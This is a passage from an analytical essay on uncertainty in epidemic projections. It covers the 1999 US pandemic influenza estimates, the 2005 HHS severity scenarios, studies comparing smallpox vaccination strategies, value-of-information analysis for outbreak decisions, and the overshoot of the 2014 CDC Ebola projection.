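| 5th percentile | 55,000 | 127,000 |
| Mean | 89,000 | 207,000 |
| 95th percentile | 122,000 | 285,000 |
| Highest run | 135,000 | 315,000 |

The headline range runs from the mean estimate at a 15 percent attack rate to the mean at 35 percent. Because deaths are proportional to the attack rate, the upper figure is 35/15, or 2.33, times the lower one. The ranges for hospital admissions (314,000 to 734,000) and economic cost ($71.3 billion to $166.5 billion) have the same ratio. The width of these ranges reflects only the choice of 15 and 35 percent as endpoints, and would have been the same if the death rates had been known exactly. Deaths range from 55,000 at the 5th percentile with a 15 percent attack rate to 285,000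 at the 95th percentile with a 35 percent attack rate, a ratio of more than five. Meltzer and colleagues reported these percentiles in the article but gave only the means in the abstract.

Recalculating from the published distributions shows that the death rate of high-risk adults aged 20 to 64 accounts for about 93 percent of the variance in deaths at any given attack rate. A background paper, *Modeling the economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States* (Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda, 1999), gives the source of the range used for that rate. Among people aged 45 to 64 in Oregon, influenza epidemics had killed 0.1 per 1,000 of those with one high-risk condition and 5.72 per 1,000 of those with two or more. The researchers converted these figures to deaths per case and used them as the ends of a uniform distribution. But the model needs the average death rate across both groups, which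 depends on how many patients are in each. The uniform distribution ignores that mix, so counts of patients in each group might have narrowed the range.

The published percentiles also match what you would get by drawing the death rate for each of the six groups independently. A deadlier virus would probably raise the death rate in several groups at once. If all six rates rose and fell together, the 5th and 95th percentiles at a 15 percent attack rate would be about 42,000 and 138,000 deaths instead of 55,000 and 122,000.

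A second set of results in the background paper assumes different ages for the cases and puts 24.8 percent of the population at high risk instead of 15.4 percent. The mean number of deaths then ranges from 128,000 to 300,000, and the 95th percentile at the highest attack rate is 422,000. The larger high-risk share explains the whole increase, since the change in ages alone would have lowered deaths slightly. The headline range does not show how much the estimate depends on this share.

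### Whether the attack rate should have had a distribution

Meltzer and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the five attack rates because they knew of no data that could show how likely each one was. They pointed to the 1976 swine flu affair, in which the difference between a possible pandemic and a probable one had been central to the US government's decision.

Their caution about attack rates was reasonable, but they did not apply it to the death rates, for which the data were hardly better. There was also some evidence on attack rates. About 30 percent of Americans fell ill in each of the three pandemics of the 20th century, according to the 2005 pandemic plan of the US Department of Health and Human Services. That suggests 15 percent was less plausible than 30 percent, but the five equally spaced values don't show this difference.

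However, three pandemics are too few to support a narrow distribution. If the next pandemic's attack rate is equally likely to take any rank among the four, it has a 50 percent chance of falling outside the range of the earlier three. The 2009 pandemic supports this point. *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010* (Borse, Shrestha and colleagues, 2013) cites a CDC estimate of 61 million clinical cases, or about 20 percent of the population. The definition of a case differed slightly from the one used in 1999, but 20 percent is well within the 1999 bounds and outside the 25 to 35 percent suggested in the HHS plan. An analyst who had put nearly all the probability close to 30 percent would have done worse than one who gave only bounds.

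A wide distribution would have avoided that error. If every attack rate from 15 to 35 percent is equally probable and the death rates keep their published distributions, the middle 90 percent of outcomes runs from about 75,000 to 240,000 deaths. The headline range contains about three-quarters of outcomes, and the range from 55,000 to 285,000 contains about 99 percent. These figures are only as reliable as the assumption that the attack rates are equally probable, but readers could have seen from them that the headline range was neither a worst case nor a 90 percent interval. It would probably have been best to publish such a distribution, labelled as a judgement, alongside the results for each attack rate, so that planners who disagreed with the judgement could still use the results for the attack rate they preferred.

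### When vaccination pays for itself

The attack rate mattered most for the study's main purpose, finding out which groups it would be worth vaccinating. The net return is the savings from preventing illness and death minus the cost of vaccination. The savings grow with the attack rate, while the cost of vaccinating a given number of people stays the same. When vaccination cost $21 per person, the mean net return was positive for every group. At $62, it was still positive for people at high risk but could be positive or negative for everyone else.

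The table gives the net return, in millions of dollars, from vaccinating 40 percent of adults aged 20 to 64 who are not at high risk. The 5th and 95th percentiles are in brackets. "High" and "low" vaccine effectiveness mean that vaccination is assumed to prevent 70 percent and 40 percent of deaths in this group, respectively.

| Cost and effectiveness | 15% attack rate | 25% attack rate | 35% attack rate |
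|---|---|---|---|
| $21, high | 1,470 (1,043 to 1,893) | 3,156 (2,453 to 3,847) | 4,842 (3,870 to 5,800) |
| $62, high | −653 (−1,109 to −194) | 978 (260 to 1,663) | 2,609 (1,638 to 3,550) |
| $62, low | −1,339 (−1,669 to −982) | −165 (−703 to 365) | 1,009 (287 to 1,726) |

With the expensive, highly effective vaccine, the whole 90 percent interval is below zero at a 15 percent attack rate and above zero at 25 percent. Changing the attack rate reverses the sign of the result, while varying the sampled inputs at either rate does not. Interpolating between the columns gives a break-even attack rate of about 19 percent for the more effective vaccine and 26 percent for the less effective one. A planner therefore needs the probability that the attack rate will exceed those values, which Meltzer and colleagues declined to estimate. Even the rough evidence from past pandemics would have favoured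 vaccination.

According to the article's abstract, vaccinating people who are not at high risk would cause net losses at a cost of $62 per person vaccinated and an attack rate of 25 percent. The background tables show losses in all three age groups only for the less effective vaccine. With the more effective vaccine, the mean return is positive for children and for adults under 65.

The researchers also calculated how much it would be worth spending each year to prepare for mass vaccination. They multiplied the net return by the annual probability of a pandemic, for which they again used fixed values, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 30. The results ranged from $48 million to $2.18 billion a year. The lowest figure combines the unfavourable values of all the fixed inputs, including attack rate, vaccine cost and effectiveness, and the highest combines the favourable ones. A 45-fold range with no probabilities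 attached gives little guidance on how much to budget, although it shows which assumptions the budget depends on.

Death rates affected the returns even more than attack rates did, because deaths made up about 83 percent of the pandemic's economic cost. When Meltzer and colleagues halved the death rates of people not at high risk, vaccinating them at $62 produced a mean loss in every age group, even when the attack rate was raised from 15 to 25 percent. They also tried a quarter of the original death rates, but did not report the effect of rates above the original.

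### The 2005 figure of 1.9 million deaths

A draft of the federal pandemic plan from August 2004 still cited the range of 89,000 to 207,000 deaths. A new draft in October 2005 had a worst case of more than 1.9 million, according to CIDRAP News (2005), a news service at the University of Minnesota. In the final plan, which came out that November, HHS presented two scenarios:

| | Moderate (like 1957 or 1968) | Severe (like 1918) |
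|---|---|---|
| People ill | 90 million | 90 million |
| Hospital admissions | 865,000 | 9.9 million |
| Deaths | 209,000 | 1,903,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 cases | 2.3 | 21 |

Both scenarios have an attack rate of 30 percent, so the ninefold difference in deaths comes entirely from severity. The moderate scenario is about as severe as the 1999 model, which had a mean of 2.2 deaths per 1,000 cases. HHS in effect reversed the 1999 design by fixing the attack rate and setting low and high bounds on severity. The historical record supports that choice, because attack rates in the three 20th-century pandemics were similar, while the plan's estimates of US deaths are about 500,000 for 1918 and 34,000 for 1968.

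The 1999 range was low because its death rates came mainly from epidemics between 1957 and the early 1970s. Data from 1918 helped determine the ages of the cases, but not their death rates. Even the highest run in the background paper, 472,000 deaths, was below the toll of 1918, when the country had about two-fifths as many people. Scaled to the population of the late 1990s, that toll would be about 1.3 million. Meltzer and colleagues noted that better medical care might reduce the impact of the next pandemic. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths than in 1918, but not to assign zero probability to a pandemic that severe.

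In *Basic Instructions and Template of Draft Report*, a guide for local planners, Meltzer (2006) called estimates based on the 1999 death rates "conservatively low" and labelled them "1968-type". For a 1918-type pandemic, he told planners to multiply the rates by 8.22. He derived this factor by applying death rates per case from 1918 to the 2002 US population. At a 15 percent attack rate, this gave about 952,000 deaths, compared with 116,000 from the 1999 model. Doubling the attack rate to 30 percent gives 1.905 million deaths, almost exactly the figure in the HHS plan, so that figure probably comes from a similar calculation.

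The factor of 8.22 is an average across age groups. The factor was 12.0 for the youngest, 8.9 for working-age adults and 3.4 for the oldest, so a planner who applies 8.22 to every group gets about the right total but overestimates deaths among the old and underestimates them among the young. Meltzer also applied the factor to hospital admissions, while warning that no data supported doing so.

The old range remained in use after the new plan appeared. *Pandemic Flu Questions and Answers* (2005), a CDC information sheet dated 28 November, repeated the figures of 89,000 to 207,000 deaths but said they were for a "medium-level" pandemic, a condition missing from the original headline.

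### The pandemic of 2009

The next influenza pandemic was much milder than either analysis had allowed for. Borse and colleagues give the CDC's estimate of 12,500 US deaths between April 2009 and April 2010, or about 0.2 per 1,000 cases. That rate is one-eleventh of the 1999 model's mean. Vaccination explains very little of the difference, since Borse and colleagues estimate that it prevented only 200 to 500 deaths.

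No draw from the 1999 distributions could have produced this result. With all six death rates at their minimum and an attack rate of 20 percent, the model gives about 48,000 deaths. *Risk Factors for Mortality among 2009 A/H1N1 Influenza Hospitalizations in Maricopa County* reports a wider preliminary estimate of 7,500 to 44,100 US deaths from May to December 2009, and its upper end is also below 48,000.

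The model also fits the 1968 pandemic poorly. The 34,000 deaths of that year correspond to about 45,000 in the larger population of the late 1990s, but the lowest run at a 30 percent attack rate gives about 88,000. An older population with more chronic illness might account for some of the gap. The background paper suggests another reason, that the death rates for people not at high risk were probably too high because they came from data that included high-risk patients. The sampled distribution of severity was therefore too narrow at both ends, although observed attack rates fell within the simple bounds.

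The 2005 plan had a similar gap at the mild end. HHS gave no probability for either scenario, and in its implementation plan it based its own planning on the severe one. In an update to the plan, HHS (2017) acknowledged that it had lacked specific guidance for a pandemic like that of 2009 because it had prepared only for a very severe one, although it was able to adapt the capabilities it had built.

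## Smallpox and influenza control plans under full parameter uncertainty

In the 1999 influenza study, how much an uncertain parameter mattered depended on the decision being made. Two later studies used full probability distributions for disease parameters to examine how uncertainty affected a control plan, one for smallpox released by terrorists and the other for influenza.

### What thirteen old epidemics say about smallpox

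Elderd, Dukic and Dwyer (2006), in *Uncertainty in predictions of disease spread and public health responses to bioterrorism*, compared two responses to a smallpox outbreak in a city of 10 million. Mass vaccination covers everybody as soon as the outbreak begins, while trace vaccination covers only the contacts of infected people. Health workers had used trace vaccination in the last stages of eradicating smallpox, and some researchers argued that it would work as well as mass vaccination and cost less. The American and British governments planned for mass vaccination.

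Elderd and colleagues used the SEIR model, which adds a latent period to the SIR model, and took their priors from the medical literature. The prior for R0 had a median of 4 and a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 23.7, wide enough to include earlier estimates. The prior for the infectious period was tighter because it was based on records of individual patients, with a median of about 16 days and an interval from 11 to 22.

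They then updated these priors using data on deaths in 13 epidemics of the 18th and 19th centuries. Five struck populations that had been exposed to smallpox before, including Boston in 1721 and Mauritius in 1891. The other eight struck Native American communities at missions in what is now Mexico and the southwestern United States, where the disease was new. Because nobody knew which group a modern city would resemble, the researchers analysed the two groups separately, as Old World and New World epidemics.

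For the Old World epidemics, the posterior median of R0 was 7.1, with a 95 percent credible interval from 5.0 to 15.3. For the New World epidemics, it was 17.5 (5.9 to 59.5). One reason the intervals are so wide is that epidemics with a high R0 all infect nearly the same share of people. By the attack-rate formula used earlier, an epidemic with an R0 of 5 infects 99 percent of a susceptible population, so the total number of deaths is almost no help in distinguishing an R0 of 5 from one of 15. Only the speed of the epidemic can distinguish them, and the data were monthly counts, with 4 to 14 points per epidemic.

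An epidemic's speed also depends on the latent and infectious periods, which were uncertain too. When the researchers fixed every disease parameter except R0, the posterior for R0 became much narrower. For the Old World epidemics, its median rose only from 7.1 to 7.3, so comparing the medians alone would not show the missing uncertainty.

### The choice between mass and trace vaccination

Elderd and colleagues drew many sets of parameters from the posterior and ran each set through a vaccination model twice, once with trace vaccination and once with mass vaccination. With the Old World parameters, the most likely result was about 100,000 more deaths under trace vaccination, and the chance of at least 200,000 more was 17 percent or higher. With the New World parameters, the median difference was 1.93 million deaths. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the difference came from trace vaccination,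 because its success depends heavily on how fast the disease spreads. Mass vaccination kept deaths very low in either case.

Fixing the other parameters, and so leaving out their uncertainty, narrowed the distribution and also shifted its median in directions an analyst could not easily have guessed. For the Old World parameters, the median difference rose from 113,000 to 206,000 deaths, and the chance of at least 200,000 more deaths rose from 17 percent to over 50 percent. For the New World parameters, the median fell from 1.93 million to 1.15 million.

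A low–high analysis that varied only R0 would have had the same problem. It would probably still have favoured mass vaccination, which did better under all four priors for R0 that the researchers tried. The distribution therefore did not change which plan looked better, but it provided the 17 percent figure. That figure matters to a planner who must weigh the lives saved against the cost of vaccinating 10 million people, or who especially wants to avoid a catastrophe.

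That probability also depends on assumptions outside the posterior. In their main analysis, Elderd and colleagues assumed 50 traceable contacts per case and 5,000 vaccinators. With 300 contacts and 10,000 vaccinators, the median difference fell from 113,000 deaths to 17,000. They treated these assumptions as scenarios, without probabilities, which is reasonable because a government can hire more vaccinators. But the change lowered the median difference by more than fixing the disease parameters had raised it, so the 17 percent applies only to a city with the smaller workforce.

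They acknowledged that the model was simple and assumed equal mixing. To test whether more detail would help, they let people differ in susceptibility. The interval for R0 narrowed to between 5.4 and 10.4, but the chance of at least 200,000 more deaths fell only from 17 to 15 percent. The width of the R0 interval was evidently a poor guide to the uncertainty about the decision.

The priors also treated the disease parameters as independent. Elderd and colleagues had no data on how the parameters were related, and expected that modelling those relationships would widen the results. It could also have narrowed them, because a link between parameters can rule out some combinations, as the worked example showed. Updating the priors on the epidemic data does create such links in the posterior, but only those that a few monthly death counts can support.

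### Giving each population its own R0

The 2006 analysis assumed a common R0 for all the epidemics in each group. The researchers recognised that this was unrealistic but called it conservative, since separate values would very likely add uncertainty. They later tested this in *Population-level differences in disease transmission* (Elderd, Dwyer and Dukic, 2013) by reanalysing the same 13 epidemics with a hierarchical model, which gives each population its own R0 and estimates the distribution those values come from.

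This fitted the data far better. For the Old World populations, the interval for the average R0 widened from 5.2–7.7 to 3.2–14.4, so the earlier assumption had understated the uncertainty. But a wider distribution does not necessarily raise the chance of 200,000 extra deaths, because it also includes milder epidemics, which trace vaccination works better against. The 2013 study did not repeat the vaccination analysis.

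Its common-R0 interval, 5.2 to 7.7, is much narrower than the 5.0 to 15.3 published in 2006 for the same five epidemics. Elderd and colleagues call the differences slight and attribute them to one change in the data, a zero added to the start of each series to mark a time before anybody had died. But the upper end of the interval fell by half, and the New World median fell from 17.5 to 8.0. A credible interval does not include uncertainty about choices like this one, which mattered about as much here as the assumption of a common R0.

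The 2013 paper criticises the common practice of estimating R0 separately for each outbreak and reporting the lowest and highest values, because such a range describes the outbreaks at hand and does not measure uncertainty about the average. The criticism is correct, but earlier work on single epidemics had suggested an R0 between 3.5 and 12, which is much closer to the hierarchical interval of 3.2 to 14.4 than the Bayesian interval from the common-R0 model is. The simple range was closer because it included the variation between outbreaks that the common-R0 model assumed did not exist.

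R0 in a modern city remains uncertain under either method. Among the five Old World populations, larger ones tended to have a lower R0, with a correlation of −0.91, but five points are too few to establish a rule, and the largest population had only 37,000 people. If the pattern is real, applying the average R0 of these populations to a city of 10 million would exaggerate the speed of the epidemic and the advantage of mass vaccination.

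### An influenza plan with a 50 percent chance of success

A different mistake is to plan for the best estimate. Modellers often calculate the level of vaccination or treatment that would just prevent an epidemic if every parameter had its most likely value. *Probabilistic uncertainty analysis of epidemiological modeling to guide public health intervention policy* (2014) assigned distributions to the parameters of an influenza model and found that control levels chosen this way had only about a 50 percent chance of ending transmission.

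A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a vaccine fully protects a share $e$ of the people who receive it and has no effect on the rest. If a share $v$ of the population is vaccinated at random, each case infects on average $R_0(1 - ev)$ people at the start. Transmission dies out if this is below 1, which requires

$$v > \frac{1 - 1/R_0}{e}.$$

Let R0 lie between 1.2 and 1.6 and $e$ between 50 and 90 percent, with all values in each range equally likely and the two independent. The midpoints, 1.4 and 70 percent, give a required coverage of 41 percent. The table below shows the chance that this and other coverage levels would be enough.

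| Share of population vaccinated | How a planner might choose it | Chance of ending transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | Low R0 and high effectiveness | 0% |
| 41% | Midpoint of both | 52% |
| 57% | Target of a 90% chance | 90% |
| 62% | Target of a 95% chance | 95% |
| 75% | High R0 and low effectiveness | 100% |

The plan based on the midpoints has no safety margin. It fails if the virus is slightly more contagious than expected or the vaccine slightly less effective, unless one offsets the other. Its chance of success is about one-half because the best estimate lies near the middle of the distribution. Better data would narrow the distribution but would not improve these odds if planners still used the midpoints.

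A low–high analysis would have shown that the required coverage could be anywhere from 19 to 75 percent. From that range, a planner could see that relying on 41 percent is risky and that vaccinating 75 percent would be safe whatever the shape of the distributions. The range does not show that 62 percent coverage already has a 95 percent chance of being enough, and that the remaining 13 percentage points therefore add very little safety. This hardly matters if vaccine is plentiful, but it could be decisive if vaccine is scarce.

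The chance of ending transmission is also a strict standard, because a plan that nearly stops transmission still counts as a complete failure. If R0 were 1.5 and the vaccine protected 70 percent of recipients, vaccinating 41 percent of the population would not stop the epidemic, but only about 9 percent of people would be infected, compared with 58 percent without vaccination. A planner who wants to limit illness should look at the distribution of infections as well as the chance of success.

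R0 can even be the wrong parameter to vary. *Bayesian uncertainty quantification for transmissibility of influenza, norovirus and Ebola* held R0 constant and examined two treatments given after a delay. One worked like quarantine and was effective whenever it was given. Its effect on total infections was predictable to within a few percentage points. The other, modelled on antiviral drugs, worked only during the latent period, and the uncertainty in the share of people infected reached almost 50 percentage points. Because this uncertainty was present with R0 fixed, two runs with a low and a high R0 would not have revealed it.

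### When the best plan survives the uncertainty

In other studies, uncertainty affected the projected size of the epidemic more than it affected the choice of plan. Li, Bjornstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, ran 37 published models of the 2014 Ebola epidemic with five possible interventions. The projected caseloads varied widely, but in most models safer funerals and reduced transmission in the community were the two best options. They concluded that the uncertainty that most interests epidemiologists may not be the one that matters most for managing an outbreak. Mbah, Medlock and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal targeting of seasonal influenza vaccination toward younger ages*, found that giving more influenza vaccine to younger people remained the better strategy under parameter uncertainty.

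The clearest test used outbreaks whose course was already known. In *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks* (2018), Probert, Jewell and colleagues re-examined the foot-and-mouth epidemics among livestock in Britain in 2001 and in Miyazaki, Japan, in 2010. For each week, they fitted a Bayesian model to the data available at the time and simulated several forms of culling and vaccination, aiming to end the outbreak with the fewest animals culled. They then repeated the simulations with parameters estimated from the whole epidemic.

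One week into the outbreak in Britain, the model overestimated the average number of animals culled under the vaccination strategies about tenfold. Yet vaccination around infected farms already ranked first, as it did throughout the outbreak, and by week five the whole ranking of strategies matched the one made with hindsight. Better information about the locations of infected farms improved the comparison more than better estimates of the transmission parameters did.

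The early analysis ranked the policies correctly, but it could still have misled the government because it badly understated the gap between them. In the second week, the projections for vaccination overlapped with those for a milder policy of culling only infected farms and their riskiest contacts. A minister could reasonably have chosen the milder policy, since it seemed to add few animal losses and avoided the difficulties of vaccination. With parameters from the full epidemic, its expected performance was very poor.

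Rankings of interventions become less stable when their effectiveness is also uncertain. Li, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, studied Ebola again, using many models and a wide range of effectiveness for three kinds of intervention. The best choice depended on the disease model, the effectiveness of each intervention and the budget. Learning more before choosing could reduce the expected number of cases by more than half. Learning about the disease was most useful with a large budget, but learning how well the interventions worked was equally important with a small one. This resembles the smallpox study, where the number of vaccinators mattered a great deal.

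### The value of information

The calculation behind that estimate is called value-of-information analysis. It measures uncertainty by how much a decision would improve if the uncertainty disappeared. Let $L(d, \theta)$ be the loss (in deaths or money, say) from decision $d$ when the parameters have the values $\theta$. The expected value of perfect information is

$$\text{EVPI} = \min_d \mathrm{E}_\theta[L(d,\theta)] - \mathrm{E}_\theta\!\left[\min_d L(d,\theta)\right].$$

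The first term is the expected loss from the single decision that is best on average. The second is the expected loss if the planner could learn the true parameters before choosing. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that the difference is an upper limit on the expected gain from any new data. A similar calculation for one parameter at a time shows which parameter is most worth studying, and *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) recommends this use for setting research priorities.

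If one decision is best for every plausible set of parameters, the two terms are equal and the information has no value, even if outcomes vary widely. This would be true in the smallpox example if mass vaccination saved lives in every draw and the planner cared only about deaths.

Value-of-information analysis can use just low, medium and high values, provided that they have probabilities. Eze, Geard and colleagues (2023), in *Value of information analysis for pandemic response*, applied it to intensive-care beds for Covid-19 in an Asia-Pacific island settlement of 450,000 people. The options were to add 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 beds. R0, the severity of cases and the infectiousness of children could each be low, medium or high, giving 27 combinations. For each combination, the researchers used the 95th percentile of the simulated bed shortages. This shortage was zero in 15 combinations and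 reached 1,584 beds in the worst.

The value of information depended on how much harm unused beds would do by taking resources from other patients. If they did no harm, the best choice was always to buy 200 beds, and information was worth nothing despite the enormous range of shortages. If each unused bed did 0.8 times as much harm as a missing one and all combinations were equally likely, perfect information was worth 65 beds. Without that information, the best choice in this case was to buy none, although the average shortage was 305 beds.

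That penalty is close to the point where the best choice switches from 50 beds to none, and information tends to be most valuable near such a switch. In *Health and economic burden of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) disease*, a study of 72 countries, the value of information also peaked at the levels of willingness to pay where the best policy changed, first from no intervention to vaccinating mothers and then to giving infants antibodies.

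Eze and colleagues found that severity was the most valuable parameter to learn about, followed by R0, and that learning the infectiousness of children had no value. They got zero because they averaged the shortage over the other two parameters before choosing the number of beds, which hid the many combinations without any shortage. The average shortages were 221, 310 and 385 beds for low, medium and high infectiousness. All three are above the 200-bed maximum, so the best choice in their model was always to buy the maximum. Applying the standard definition of the value of information to their published table, with equal probabilities and the same penalty of 0.8, gives about 42 beds for severity, 12 for R0 and 5 for children's infectiousness. The order is the same, but learning that children were highly infectious would have justified buying 100 or 150 beds instead of none.

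None of these figures includes the harm caused by waiting for the information. *Control fast or control smart* describes real options, a method from finance that some modellers use to estimate the benefit of delaying control measures until more is known. In an epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days, like the one in the worked example, infections would grow 16-fold during a two-week study. Acting at once may then be better than waiting for even very valuable information, unless the planner can start with an easily reversed measure and collect the data in the meantime.

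## The 2014 projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases

In late August 2014, Ebola was spreading through Liberia and Sierra Leone faster than health workers could isolate the sick. People catch the virus from the body fluids of the sick and the dead, so both home care and traditional funerals spread it. A CDC team led by Martin Meltzer, who had also worked on the 1999 influenza estimate, calculated how many cases there would be if nobody did anything more to stop the disease. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected about 550,000 cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correction for underreporting.

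CDC's *Fact Sheet*, issued with the projection, called this a range. It consists of one projection and the same projection multiplied by about 2.5.

### A spreadsheet with three groups of patients

The team built its model, EbolaResponse, in Excel. The model follows people day by day through an incubation period averaging 6.3 days and an infectious period of 6 days. It divides patients into three groups, shown here with their shares in Liberia in late August.

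| Where patients were | People infected by each patient | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.12 | 10% |
| Home or community, with precautions and safe burial | 0.18 | 8% |
| Home, with no effective isolation | 1.8 | 82% |

The average patient therefore infected about 1.5 others, and the epidemic grew. Meltzer and colleagues set a target of 70 percent of patients in the first two groups, which would lower the average to about 0.65 and shrink the epidemic almost as fast as it had grown. By the same arithmetic, growth would stop once just under half of patients were in those groups, so the target had some margin for error. If unisolated patients infected 2.3 people each, the upper end of an interval the team cited from a 1995 outbreak, growth would stop at about 61 percent.

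The team fitted the model by adjusting the infection risks, the shares of patients in each group and the number of cases arriving from elsewhere until the curve matched the cumulative case counts. They judged the match by eye. The model estimated 1,552 cases in Liberia by 28 August, against 1,550 reported. With so many adjustable inputs, a close match was almost guaranteed, so it was not evidence that the growth would continue.

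Comparing the projections with later counts was a better test. The model projected 2,618 cases in Liberia by 9 September, and the country reported 2,407, an error of +8.8 percent after 11 days. The model projected 1,505 cases in Sierra Leone by 13 September, and the country reported 1,620. The team gave this error as −7.6 percent, although dividing by the reported number, as they did for Liberia, gives −7.1 percent.

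These errors are small, but they had little time to grow. If they came entirely from the growth rates and kept compounding, the projections for 20 January would be about three times the true number for Liberia and about half for Sierra Leone.

### The factor of 2.5

Many cases were missing from the official counts. To estimate how many, Meltzer and colleagues compared two estimates of the number of hospital beds in use in Liberia on 28 August. Their model, fitted to reported cases, gave 143, while experts estimated 320. They chose a correction factor of 2.5, multiplied the case counts by it and refitted the model. They changed some of the numbers of imported cases but kept the same transmission risks, so the January total also rose about 2.5-fold.

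The ratio of 320 to 143 is 2.2, and the team did not explain why it used 2.5 instead. With the factor of 2.5, the refitted model had 367 beds in use, 15 percent more than the experts' figure. A factor of 2.2 would have lowered the upper projection from 1.4 million to about 1.2 million.

The calculation also depends on how many patients go to hospital and how long they stay, which the team took from an earlier outbreak in Uganda. If the average Liberian patient had used a bed for 25% longer than assumed, 320 occupied beds would imply a factor of only 1.8. But full treatment units may have been turning patients away, in which case the number of occupied beds would understate the number of cases.

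Meltzer and colleagues applied this comparison, from one day in Liberia, to both countries and the whole period. By January 2015, CDC had consulted experts in each country and lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2015). Meanwhile, other modellers had adopted the original factor, for example in *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia*.

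If the correction was right, 550,000 was the number of cases the authorities would record and 1.4 million was the number of people who would fall ill. The two published figures are therefore not low and high estimates of the same quantity, although the team described the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty about future cases.

### Small differences in growth over 145 days

The team did not vary transmission, the input that matters most over a long period, but they reported that cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. Continued growth at those rates over the 145 days from 28 August to 20 January gives the following numbers of reported cases.

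| | Cases on 28 August | Doubling time | Growth in 145 days | Cases on 20 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 1,550 | 15 days | 813-fold | 1,260,000 |
| Liberia | 1,550 | 20 days | 152-fold | 236,000 |
| Sierra Leone | 1,117 | 30 days | 29-fold | 32,000 |
| Sierra Leone | 1,117 | 40 days | 12-fold | 14,000 |

The two Liberian results differ by a factor of more than five. Together, the two countries would have between 250,000 and 1.3 million reported cases before correction for underreporting. The higher Liberian figure is 29 percent of the population, so in practice the shrinking number of susceptible people would lower it. The gap between the two results would still be wider than the factor of 2.5 used to correct for underreporting.

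Two more runs of the spreadsheet would have shown this uncertainty. In its January 2015 update, CDC published upper and lower levels around its best estimate to show how much even a small change in conditions could alter the number of cases.

Meltzer and colleagues listed the risk of long projections among their limitations and suggested that about three months might be a more suitable limit, although their own projections ran almost five months ahead, to January. They also warned that this epidemic might differ from earlier ones, that the bed estimates rested on expert opinion, that underreporting could vary by time and place, and that their control scenarios ignored logistics. The abstract gave only the projections for 30 September, which were 8,000 cases, or 21,000 after correction for underreporting, but the January figures made headlines.

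### How far the projection missed

The European Union's disease control agency, ECDC, listed 21,427 reported cases by 12 January 2015 in its *Epidemiological update* (2015). In *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy*, AP described the CDC estimate as 65 times worse than what happened, which is the ratio of 1.4 million to about 21,000.

That ratio compares all cases, reported or not, with reported cases only. It also includes cases in Guinea, which the projection did not cover. Liberia and Sierra Leone had 18,512 reported cases on 12 January and 19,140 by 25 January, according to the World Health Organization's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015). The comparable projection of 550,000 was about 29 times too high.

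Even the slower doubling times would have given 13 times the reported total, so varying the growth rate within the team's own range would not have brought the outcome inside the bounds. Nearly all of the error would have been in Liberia, which had 8,622 reported cases by 25 January, whereas the slower doubling time implies at least 236,000. Sierra Leone had 10,518, not far below the 14,000 that a 40-day doubling time implies.

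### A conditional projection can still be wrong

The defence is that 1.4 million was a projection of what would happen "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", not a prediction. The team also wrote that the higher figures would become very unlikely as governments acted. "Our forecasts are based on the idea that nothing will change," Meltzer said in Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*. Much had changed by then, including the deployment of about 3,000 US military personnel to West Africa since September.

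Rivers and 23 co-authors made a similar argument in *Ebola* (2014), a letter to Nature, after the journal reported that field data contradicted the published models. They added that case counts below the projected baseline were an early sign that the response was working.

This defence rebuts the criticism that the projection was a failed forecast, but it does not show that there would have been 550,000 reported cases without further action. If that figure was too high, the gap between it and the actual count overstates the effect of the response.

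Some evidence suggests that the baseline was too high. The projection assumed no *additional* measures, but those already in place were having an effect. In Lofa County, one of the worst-affected parts of Liberia, cases began to fall in late August, according to *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*. The government had declared a state of emergency on 6 August, and a treatment centre in Lofa had expanded from 10 beds to 100. Liberia's outbreak as a whole peaked in September (Gignoux, Idowu and colleagues, 2015, *Use of Capture–Recapture to Estimate Underreporting of Ebola Virus Disease*). The projection appeared late that month, so the aid it prompted can hardly have started the decline, though it may have hastened it.

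A later CDC analysis also suggests that interventions explain only part of the gap between projected and reported cases. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, compared the roughly 23,000 reported cases originally projected for Liberia by 31 October with the 6,525 actually reported. They then fitted the same model to data up to mid-November and estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials had prevented 9,097 cases since 23 September. Adding those to the 6,218 cases in the fitted model gives about 15,300 cases without these measures. The original projection was about 50% higher than that, even though it assumed that some patients would be isolated. The remaining difference could reflect earlier control measures, changes in behaviour or a projected growth rate that was too high from the start.

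The model's structure was also a problem, because a model like EbolaResponse produces exponential growth until conditions change or susceptible people become scarce. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, found that local outbreaks mostly grew more slowly than exponentially. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale control. They attribute this to people becoming more careful and to infections clustering within families, where there are soon no new people to infect.

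They recommend more flexible models, such as the generalized growth model:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC^p.$$

Here $C$ is the cumulative number of cases, $r$ sets the speed of growth and $p$ determines how growth changes as the epidemic gets larger. If $p$ is 1, growth is exponential. Suppose the two countries start with their 2,667 reported cases of late August and a growth rate that would double them in 19 days. By 20 January, they would have about 530,000 cases with $p$ at 1, 98,000 at 0.8 and 35,000 at 0.5. These values of $p$ are only illustrations. The modellers could not have estimated local values from public data, because district counts became available only in November. But the exercise suggests that assuming exponential growth mattered more than the doubling time or the correction factor.

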